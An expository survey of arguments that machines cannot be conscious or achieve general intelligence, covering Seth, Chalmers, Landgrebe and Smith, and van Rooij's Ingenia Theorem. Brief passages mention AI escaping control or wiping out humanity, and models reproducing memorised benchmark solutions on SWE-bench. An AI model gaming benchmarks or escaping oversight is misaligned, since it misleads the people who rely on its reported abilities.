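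Seth presented the view to a wider audience in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize essay competition. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* quotes the essay's thesis that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation", but its title is a much stronger claim.

Seth starts from predictive processing, a group of theories in which the brain continually predicts its sensory signals and corrects its mistakes. What a person consciously sees is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control them. For example, it can predict a healthy blood pressure and act to make the prediction come true. Seth thinks this helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision presents objects in space.

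Each neuron must also keep itself alive. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful forms of oxygen, so it is hard to separate their signaling from their metabolism. Seth connects perception with metabolism through the free energy principle, a disputed theory that living things persist by minimizing a quantity closely related to prediction error.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* thinks that this principle, if correct, makes conscious language models more likely. Language models learn by reducing prediction errors. In reply to a similar worry, Seth says that prediction in an organism is a continuous physical process, of which algorithms are "pale shadows".

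Seth's account may explain why human experience has so much to do with the body, but it doesn't follow that a system without a living body would have no experience. Seth himself says it is easier to defend the claim that we can understand our own consciousness only in light of our being alive than the claim that consciousness itself depends on a living substrate.

He doesn't extend the argument to intelligence in general. Intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligence may itself be intelligent. He also says some forms of intelligence may depend on biological processes too intricate to simulate well, but he doesn't claim to have shown this.

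### Replacing neurons one at a time

In his best-known argument for conscious machines, David Chalmers imagines gradually replacing a person's neurons with silicon parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person keeps talking and acting as before. If consciousness disappeared during the process, either replacing a single neuron ended it, or it slowly faded while the person kept insisting that colors looked as bright as ever. Both seem implausible, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

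Ned Block objects that the argument from gradual neuron replacement begs the question. If consciousness depends on biology, then it would change as the neurons were replaced, and the person might not notice, just as people often fail to notice a room slowly getting darker. But people usually notice once the room is completely dark, and Block's reply requires that someone could lose all experience without ever noticing, which is odd but not necessarily impossible.

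The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that silicon parts could do what neurons do. Cao's example is nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon brain would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in an enormous number of places. If the parts didn't respond exactly as neurons do, the person's behavior would change, and there would be less reason to think consciousness had survived. Seth adds that we can't learn much about the actual world by imagining a replacement that we have good reason to think is impossible.

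These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could make an exact replacement. But consciousness doesn't seem to require that neurons always respond the same way. Coffee and a mild fever both change how they respond, and people stay conscious. A silicon part might only have to preserve the features that matter for consciousness, and nitric oxide may or may not be one of them.

Chalmers's thought experiment also replaces only the brain. The person still has a beating heart and a stomach that needs food, so Thompson and Jaeger could say that a living organism is still there. To show that life is unnecessary, the thought experiment would have to replace the rest of the body too.

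Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, use a similar case to challenge biological naturalists. In it, surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a digital chip that processes information in the same way. Some biological naturalists would say that the patient's consciousness has changed, but no experiment could support this, because the patient's reports and behavior would be the same in every test. Others would say that no chip could process information as living tissue does. This claim can be tested, but it implies that the tissue matters only because it makes that processing possible.

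Klatzmann and Doerig concede that an untestable claim could still be true. Functionalists have a similar problem, since the patient's reports wouldn't prove that the chip had preserved consciousness either. But Klatzmann and Doerig are right that biological naturalists have to do more than list differences between organisms and computers. Organisms are autopoietic and computers aren't, but biological naturalists still have to explain what autopoiesis enables an organism to do and how this affects consciousness.

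It is also hard to find a suitable difference between living and nonliving things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Seth himself gives an example from the 1990s, when the researcher Adrian Thompson used a process modeled on evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only with a particular layout relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain temperatures. Although the chips weren't alive, here too it was hard to separate what the system did from what it was made of.

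### Artificial life and self-maintaining robots

John von Neumann showed that patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, can copy themselves. Jaeger agrees that programs can imitate self-production in this way, but he points out that the patterns don't make the computer they run on. In a living cell, DNA carries the instructions for the enzymes that read it, as if a program built its own processor. The enzymes must also fold correctly to work, which depends on physics and on conditions throughout the cell.

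*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that training an AI system is unlike growing an organism, because training adjusts numbers on hardware that stays the same, while an embryo builds its own body. It also denies that a data center has a kind of metabolism because it uses energy. The data center uses that energy to run a program, but its hardware has no interest in whether the program survives.

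Robots are a harder case. Seth accepts that a robot could have a real need to maintain its energy and avoid damage, and could regulate itself accordingly, but he says this would not be autopoiesis. A robot that also replaced its own worn-out parts would still rely on a factory to make them, but organisms rely on others too. Human bodies, for example, can't make vitamin C and have to get it from food. Defenders of the biological view would have to say how much of itself a system must produce.

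*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests that the important feature of life may be how a self-maintaining individual is organized. If we can describe that organization in terms of information, an artificial system might have it without being made of living tissue. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that biological naturalism can be a kind of functionalism, because another material might have the same causal powers as the brain. Seth doesn't object to this, as long as the functions are ones that make something alive.

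The biologist Michael Levin's group has also made new creatures, called "xenobots", out of living frog cells. The cells organize themselves into moving clusters that behave in ways nobody would expect from the cells' usual role. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that we can draw convincing limits around what could be conscious. Xenobots blur the line between organisms and machines, but because their cells were already alive, they don't show that a machine without living parts could have a mind. They fit Jaeger's prediction that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

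### Whether reasoning needs a living body

A calculator can add correctly without any drive to stay alive, and Jaeger agrees that reasoning can be formalized. His case against artificial general intelligence therefore depends on other abilities, such as common sense and setting goals. He concludes that an AI system is extremely unlikely to escape human control and pursue its own aims, and that people should worry more about the harm narrow AI can do.

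Taylor Belrose, who spent several years studying how AI systems work internally, draws a similar distinction between organisms and machines but reaches a very different conclusion about the danger of AI. In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) argues that AI can never be conscious, because people can copy, reset and rerun a program, whereas an organism develops by itself and can't return to an earlier state. Belrose writes, "We flow like rivers, while computers tick like clocks." Yet Belrose assumes no limit on how intelligent AI may become, and thinks it could wipe out humanity and colonize galaxies while still being completely controlled by its programming.

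Belrose also compares consciousness to a dollar bill, which is genuine only if it has the right history. As with the comparison to Pete Rose's signature, it isn't obvious that consciousness depends on its origins in this way. It is also unclear why copying should matter. If a future device could copy a person exactly, nobody would conclude that the person had never been conscious.

Belrose's position is at least consistent. Anyone who thinks a machine must produce itself to outperform people at everything has to name a task that only a self-maintaining system can do. Jaeger proposes tasks that involve ambiguity and relevance, but his evidence is weakest for those tasks.

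### From living to thinking

Anyone who argues from biology that computers can never think has to assume that thinking requires agency or experience. Jaeger justifies this assumption partly by definition, since he counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. Someone who uses "think" to mean performing well can reject that definition. The assumption is much easier to accept if thinking means being conscious, which is the sense that concerns Seth.

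Another premise of the argument is that agency or experience requires self-production. Seth notes that every conscious being we know of is alive. This is some evidence, but everything that could play chess was also alive until the twentieth century. Defenders need to explain what self-production contributes. Seth's theory of prediction and bodily control is the most detailed attempt discussed here, though he doesn't claim it settles the matter.

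Finally, the argument requires that running a program is never enough for self-production. This is true of ordinary computers, which don't make their own chips. It is less clear for a computer that controls a body that can gather materials and build replacements for all its parts, including the computer. Jaeger thinks this would take new materials, a new kind of computer, and goals that belong to the machine itself, and he doubts anyone will manage it soon, if ever. Unless Rosen's argument can be repaired, this is a doubt about engineering rather than about what is possible in principle.

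## Landgrebe and Smith: the brain cannot be modeled mathematically

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company in Germany, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, also start from the fact that brains belong to living organisms. But their argument is about what mathematics can describe, and it doesn't depend on whether a computer could have experiences. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. The argument goes roughly like this:

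1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. To build a machine with this capacity, engineers would have to emulate that system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
3. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to do this.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith's book, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), defines AGI as any AI that is at least as intelligent as people or that copes with the problems around us about as well as people do. They say that, "for a priori reasons of mathematics", nobody will find a way to build it. This is a claim about performance, so unlike Ross's and Searle's arguments, it would fail if somebody built a machine that did well enough. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument.

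### What makes a system complex

A steam engine is what Landgrebe and Smith call a logic system. Engineers can list the variables that describe it, such as pressure and speed, and the list stays the same as long as the engine runs. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) contrast this with a child who learns to walk, swim and play tag. Each new skill adds ways in which the child's behavior can vary, so a model built on the old list of variables no longer fits. They count neural networks as logic systems too, because a trained network is an algorithm, even one with billions of parameters.

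The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), reviewing the book, explains the seven properties that it attributes to complex systems:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts and kinds of interaction appear, change and disappear |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, as different molecules do in a cell |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces, typically all four, act together |
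| Non-ergodicity | Averages don't predict the course that the system will take |
| Drivenness | A source of energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, and so do the states it can be in |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later |

A model of such a system is adequate if its errors don't matter for its task, according to the book's definition, which Simon (2024) quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show that every model of the brain will fall short of what AGI needs. Simon grants that nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now. But several bodies pulling on one another by gravity can also move chaotically, and NASA's approximations were still good enough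 to steer a spacecraft into an asteroid 7 million miles away.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a bottle of water at rest, for example, every molecule eventually spends about as much time in each part of the bottle as any other molecule does, so following one molecule for long enough would show how they all behave.

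Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 percent a round (the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949).

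A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds:

| First round | Second round | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | $225 |
| Win | Lose | $90 |
| Lose | Win | $90 |
| Lose | Lose | $36 |

The average is $110.25, although three of the four results leave the player with less than $100. After 100 rounds, the average would be about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses would have about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference.

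The gamble shows that an average over many people can poorly predict what will happen to one of them. But a few lines of code can model the gamble completely, so it doesn't show that computers can't model non-ergodic processes. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example doesn't apply to real complex systems, which they say lack its regularity. Their argument therefore depends on complex systems having too few recurring patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish.

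### Why learning from the past may fail

A spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted. Training adjusts the filter to make few errors on those emails, in the hope that it will also make few errors on new ones. Statistical theory supports this hope if the old and new emails come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of email is as common among the new ones as among the old. If spammers change their methods, which is an example of distribution shift, the filter may do badly even if it did well in training.

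Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are both non-ergodic, so a model trained on past human behavior will always face distribution shift. A good training record therefore "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

But a process can be non-ergodic without any distribution shift. In the gamble, the odds of winning never change, so a program that learned them from past rounds would be right about future ones. When the distribution does shift, a program may still succeed without a guarantee that it will. Someone who learned to drive in Arizona has no guarantee of driving well in snow, but many people manage it. Engineers can also keep training a system after they release it.

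Landgrebe and Smith used the example of a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco. A flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs after a ball, and the training data may contain nothing like it. Waymo has since opened a driverless taxi service to the public in San Francisco. Its cars work only in areas the company has prepared for, so they don't match human drivers everywhere, but they can handle city traffic.

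In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024), who also works at Buffalo, quotes the book's claim that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide. He objects that human drivers don't have that reliability either. He thinks what matters is whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents in total, even if they have some that people never would.

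### What neural networks and physics allow in theory

Defenders of AGI often cite the universal approximation theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a neural network with one layer of units between its input and output can match any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs, if the layer is large enough. If intelligent behavior is a function of this kind, some network can match it that closely.

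Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this network. It also assumes a fixed function and a limited range of inputs, while people live in surroundings that keep changing. They are right that the theorem doesn't show that AGI is achievable. But they accept that it rules out the objection that neural networks are too limited to represent what they would need to.

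A more ambitious reply relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary Turing machine can't simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. Unlike the Church-Turing thesis, the principle is a claim about physics. If it is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

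Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the forces and starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one course of events, so it wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment.

The standard in this last reply is too high, because people can't predict an open environment either. If a simulated person responded to events just as the original would, it would perform as well as the original, even if neither had predicted those events.

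### Impossible in principle or in practice

In their answer to Deutsch's principle, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not claim that "a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known", only that nobody can obtain the right equations, parameters and starting conditions. They describe themselves as strict materialists, and unlike Penrose's argument, theirs doesn't require the brain to do anything non-computable. They accept that the possibility of simulating a brain in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. Yet in the same paper they call their thesis "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

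University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) reports that Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine wouldn't work even if an engineer had complete plans for it, whereas Landgrebe and Smith wouldn't deny that a computer could run a complete model of a brain if someone gave them one.

In his 2022 defense of AI, Rapaport accused Landgrebe and Smith of moving from "is not" to "cannot" by finding that no known method is adequate and concluding that no method could be. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, someone could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand how the planets move. Smith told Rapaport that hoping for new methods was like defending perpetual motion. Rapaport answered that there are independent arguments against perpetual motion, and that he and Smith were debating whether there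 are any against AI.

In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith allowed that suitable methods might come one day if mathematics and physics were "fundamentally transformed". But in their 2026 paper, they say they don't believe the human mind can create the mathematics needed to model a complex system as a whole, with or without the help of computers.

This reason differs from the one in the book, where Landgrebe and Smith, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, deny that the problem lies in any shortcomings of human brains. A limit on what people can invent would be a fact about human beings, not an a priori truth of mathematics. There may be such a limit, but they haven't shown where it is.

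An obstacle can be permanent without being a matter of principle. For example, nobody will ever measure the position of every molecule in the atmosphere. If Landgrebe and Smith mean something like this, they may well be right that brains can't be copied exactly. Campero and colleagues classed their argument as degree 3, but the wording of the 2026 paper fits degree 2 better, since it describes a serious obstacle rather than a strict impossibility.

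### Whether a machine has to copy the brain

An obstacle to copying brains is an obstacle to AGI only if there is no other way to build it. Rapaport quotes the book as saying that emulating the human neurocognitive system in software is "the only way". He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works, from simulation in a looser sense, which only has to produce the same results. Many AI researchers want only the results. People also vary in intelligence, so a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

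Simon makes a similar point about hurricanes. Nobody can predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but a model can still simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, a program that couldn't predict what a particular person will decide tomorrow might still be as intelligent as a person. In his 2024 paper, Simon compares this to the electronic drum machines of the 1980s, which people used to make music even though the machines couldn't reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing.

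Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are demanding a perfect model. They say nobody knows how to model even a parrot's response to a new situation, at any level of accuracy. But engineers built language models without first working out how the brain produces language. They trained networks on text, and the networks learned to do many things that people need intelligence to do. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith say that machines can at best partly emulate the mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. This may be true, but it doesn't tell us how much a partial emulation could do.

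David Chalmers suggested that, since evolution produced intelligence without a designer, perhaps people could set up conditions in which it would evolve again. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody knows how to model evolution, and that doing so would be harder than modeling intelligence. But people can run a process without a model of it. Farmers bred dogs and wheat for thousands of years before anyone understood heredity.

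### How people manage without a model

If the world is too irregular for any model, it is hard to see how people cope with it. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to such a world "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Rapaport objects that they don't explain what gives people and other animals this ability. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith have to attribute it to some physical process and explain why no machine could contain a similar one.

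Simon thinks people don't cope as well as the argument suggests. Someone packing for a trip can't know what the weather will be, so they take both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People don't handle such systems as if they had accurate models of them, so they cope only in the sense of getting by with rules of thumb, which a computer can use too. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that brains don't cope by modeling anything, but then a machine might not need a model either.

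In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they exclude machines on the grounds that anything a computer runs "becomes a process of the logic system which is the computer itself". Simon objects that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. He also argues that programs can have many of the seven properties themselves. His examples include John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for a grid of squares produce patterns that people can discover only by running the program, and a neural network in training, whose parameters keep changing.

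The case against machines would be stronger if intelligence required all seven properties and a program couldn't have them. But Simon points out that the goal is a system as intelligent as people, which isn't obviously the same as one as complex as people. He also mentions neural organoids, clusters of living nerve cells that researchers can program. These would have the seven properties if anything artificial does, so the argument doesn't clearly exclude them.

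Landgrebe and Smith claim that engineers can't build a machine even as intelligent as an ant. They take their standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots to move around in changing surroundings and sense enough to stay alive and reproduce. Requiring reproduction would exclude nearly every robot, however clever, so failing this standard wouldn't show that machines can't be intelligent in other ways.

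### Conversation as a test

Landgrebe and Smith had applied the argument to conversation in an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They reasoned that AGI must be able to talk with people about any subject, without requiring them to make special efforts because it is a machine. But no mathematical model can describe human dialogue, they argued, so no program can produce it, and AGI is impossible.

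They named three hurdles they called insurmountable. Human dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data to train a machine. And speakers leave unsaid much of what a listener needs to understand them. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nothing close to human dialogue had been achieved. The best-known conversational programs at the time included Siri and Alexa.

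In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a program, and then decide which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona, which means they chose it more often than the real person. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

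The study doesn't refute the 2019 paper's conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith had already said that passing Turing's own version of the test was not a useful criterion for AGI, and five minutes of chat covers very little of what people can talk about. But they had also denied that anyone could train a machine to "engage convincingly in human conversation", and the study is good evidence that somebody has done so, at least for short conversations. It also weakens the case for the second hurdle, because GPT-4.5 did well even though its training data can't have included every variation in human culture.

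In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that a trained model would soon fail in some conversation, in a way that people don't. This prediction is harder to test, because the model could succeed any number of times before it fails. The prediction may be true of current models, but a machine could make some strange mistakes and still do as well as people overall.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Supporters of AGI often cite rising scores on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Landgrebe and Smith examine SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, the leading models scored nearly 80 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including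 tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because the solutions were in their training data.

Having seen the solutions makes a model's score too high, while tests that reject correct solutions make it too low.

SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark designed to keep its problems out of training data. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23 percent when the benchmark came out, while comparable models scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder, which explains some of the difference.

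The 23 percent figure was out of date by the time they cited it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, so the launch score was not a lasting limit. But OpenAI also found that roughly 30 percent of the tasks were broken, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement is real. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, even a perfect programmer would score only about 70 percent.

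Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems with other tests. When researchers hid wrong answer options from multiple-choice questions, some models could fill them in, which suggests that the questions were in the models' training data. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

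They admit that none of this proves their thesis, since a faulty test doesn't show that an ability is missing. But they predict that better tests, with constantly renewed tasks, would show that machines can't cope with sequences of words or symbols that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this already seems false, because most long messages that people type to a chatbot are new, and AlphaProof solved Olympiad problems that nobody had published. The prediction is more plausible if it is about situations unlike anything in the training data, but then Landgrebe and Smith would have to say in advance how different those situations must be.

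### Premises about models, brains and machines

The argument depends on the premise that a machine can match human intelligence only if its makers have an adequate model of the system that produces that intelligence. The brain's complexity doesn't establish this premise, because a simpler system might do the same tasks in another way.

It also requires that nobody will ever obtain such a model, either by writing equations or by training a network. Landgrebe and Smith have good evidence that today's mathematics can't fully describe a brain. To rule out AGI, they need a reason that covers future mathematics and rough models as well as exact ones. (Iris van Rooij and colleagues look for a limit of another kind, in the time that learning would take.)

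The remaining premise is that people cope with an open environment through some process that no machine could share. Ross could say that this process is partly immaterial, but Landgrebe and Smith can't. They would have to identify the physical process that lets brains respond to new situations and show that nothing people build could do the same.

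## Van Rooij and colleagues: human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the models AGI would require. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues accept that a suitable program may exist, but argue that finding it by learning from data would take far too long. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024) presents this as a mathematical proof, called the Ingenia Theorem.

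Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition is a form of computation, or at least that scientists can understand it as one. They reject the inference that, because a computer could think in principle, engineers will soon build one that does. They also worry that psychologists who treat today's AI systems as models of the mind will get a distorted picture of human thought.

### Why some searches take too long

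Imagine a lock with a row of on/off switches that opens at only one setting. Two switches have four possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. A computer that tries a billion settings a second would need the following times to try them all:

| Switches | Settings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a millionth of a second |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | About 1 second |
| 60 | About 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | About 37 years |
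| 100 | About 1.27 × 10³⁰ | About 40 trillion years |

Because the number of steps grows exponentially, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more switches in the same time. A method that took n² steps for n switches would need just 10,000 steps for 100 switches. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. If no method does, the problem is intractable.

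Van Rooij and colleagues think that a program for human-like AI may exist, and may even run quickly, but that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time. The answer to an intractable problem may still be easy to use. For example, anyone who knows the right setting for a lock with 100 switches can open it in a minute or two.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a human-like program from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The length of the situation string is n. Ingenia draws the examples from a distribution D, which determines how likely each pair is. The program must fit within a fixed amount of memory.

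Ingenia succeeds if the program, A, meets this condition for situations drawn from D:

Probability that A's behavior is human-like ≥ (number of human-like behaviors ÷ number of possible behaviors) + ε(n)

The fraction is the score random guessing would get, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviors, people might show five of them in any situation, and n is 100. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. With a margin of 1/n, or 1 percentage point, a program that was right 6 percent of the time would be good enough.

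Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways too. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, at no cost. The method needs only a non-negligible chance of success, and a good enough program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

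### The proof

The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that one of two things is true. They must say whether a fast program of at most a certain length gets every label right or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing.

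The two cases are so different that telling them apart sounds easy. But there are about as many programs 100 digits long as there are settings of the 100-switch lock, and in 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that no shortcut is likely to exist. The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behavior.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behavior.
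3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find one that beats guessing. Even if only one run in 100 succeeds, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000.
5. If no program does noticeably better than guessing, the best one won't either.
6. So Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast method can do that, Ingenia has no such method.

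The last step depends on an unproved assumption. Hirahara showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast program can check the evidence for a "yes" answer, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method, even one that makes random choices and occasionally errs. Much of modern cryptography also depends on this assumption, so it would be odd to reject the theorem only because the assumption is unproved.

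### Whether the proof is about human behavior

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, thinks the proof fails at the second step (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behavior, but the proof uses examples from any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method could work well on human behavior and fail on those other examples. Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for both kinds of distribution.

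If Ingenia's method has to work for every distribution of that kind, the proof is valid. But then it shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. A neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would also show that no program can feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which is easy. The brightness example is the stronger of the two because the rule is easy to learn for images of any size. A defender of the theorem could answer the ImageNet example by saying that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability is about what happens as problems grow.

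According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij herself suggest it is important that the proof considers only distributions a fast program can sample. If human thinking is a fast computation, human behavior has such a distribution. But so do nonsense strings that no person would produce, and the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs in a way that is quick to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Human behavior is far more regular. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

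This objection seems decisive against the proof as published. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts such arguments by the kind of computational limit they appeal to, and uses the proof as an example of how formal analysis can expose a flaw.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including hash functions, so part of human behavior may be just as hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people do this with pen and paper, and that a program could learn much more easily if the data included their intermediate steps. If the data included computer code for the same algorithm, learning it would probably be easy. Some human behavior is unpredictable, such as messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. But other people can't predict those messages either, so a human-like program wouldn't have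 to.

A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others. No learner does best on every possible problem, but one with the right bias can do very well on a particular kind. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a type of structure suited to natural images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved engineers can't find a suitable bias for human behavior in general.

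### Evolution and children

The Ingenia Theorem is consistent with the obvious fact that evolution produced human minds. Ingenia has to match human behavior that already exists, whereas evolution had none to copy, and whatever behavior our ancestors ended up with counted as human. Evolution also had more than three billion years and an enormous number of organisms to work with, so its success doesn't show that engineers could do the same in a few decades.

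But this defense makes the theorem less relevant to AGI, because engineers don't have to copy human behavior either. A machine might solve problems as well as people do while behaving quite differently, and the theorem would not apply to it.

Children are a more serious difficulty. A child starts out unable to speak, and within a few years behaves much like the people around them. If human cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain uses some method to learn from experience. Ingenia is free to use any method, including that one. Children also learn by acting and seeing what happens, but a simulated child could do this too. So at least one feasible method of learning human-like behavior seems to exist, although engineers don't know what it is.

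A natural reply is that children don't learn from data alone, because evolution has prepared their brains for the task. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argues more generally that an agent's structure limits what it can learn efficiently, that no learning method is efficient for everything, and that evolution supplies the structure learners need. This seems a good explanation of how children learn, but it supports Guerzhoy, because a child's brain would fail at Perfect-vs-Chance and still learn to behave like a person. The theorem leaves open how long engineers would need to find a structure that works as well.

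### What a worst-case result shows

A problem is intractable if no fast method solves every case of it, but many individual cases may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Each condition is a list of simple alternatives, such as "Ann comes or Bob stays home". SAT is NP-hard, but if no condition has more than two alternatives, a fast method always works. So we can't tell whether a particular set of conditions is hard just from knowing that SAT is hard in general.

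The Ingenia Theorem is unusual in allowing the program to be wrong in most situations. It is a worst-case result about distributions. Every fast learning method fails on at least one distribution, but that distribution may have nothing to do with people.

*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses a similar argument about mathematics, that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem is computationally complex. In that argument, proof discovery is a single problem with infinitely many instances, but mathematicians only ever face some of them. One of the paper's case studies is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years when a computer program solved it in 1996.

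A worst-case result can still be useful. It gives engineers a reason not to look for a method that learns everything, and it means they have to explain what makes their own problem easier. Guerzhoy's objection also doesn't show that human behavior is easy to learn.

### Whether today's systems are decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behavior even approximately. They say this applies to single abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. If a system looks human-like, they think people haven't tested it rigorously enough.

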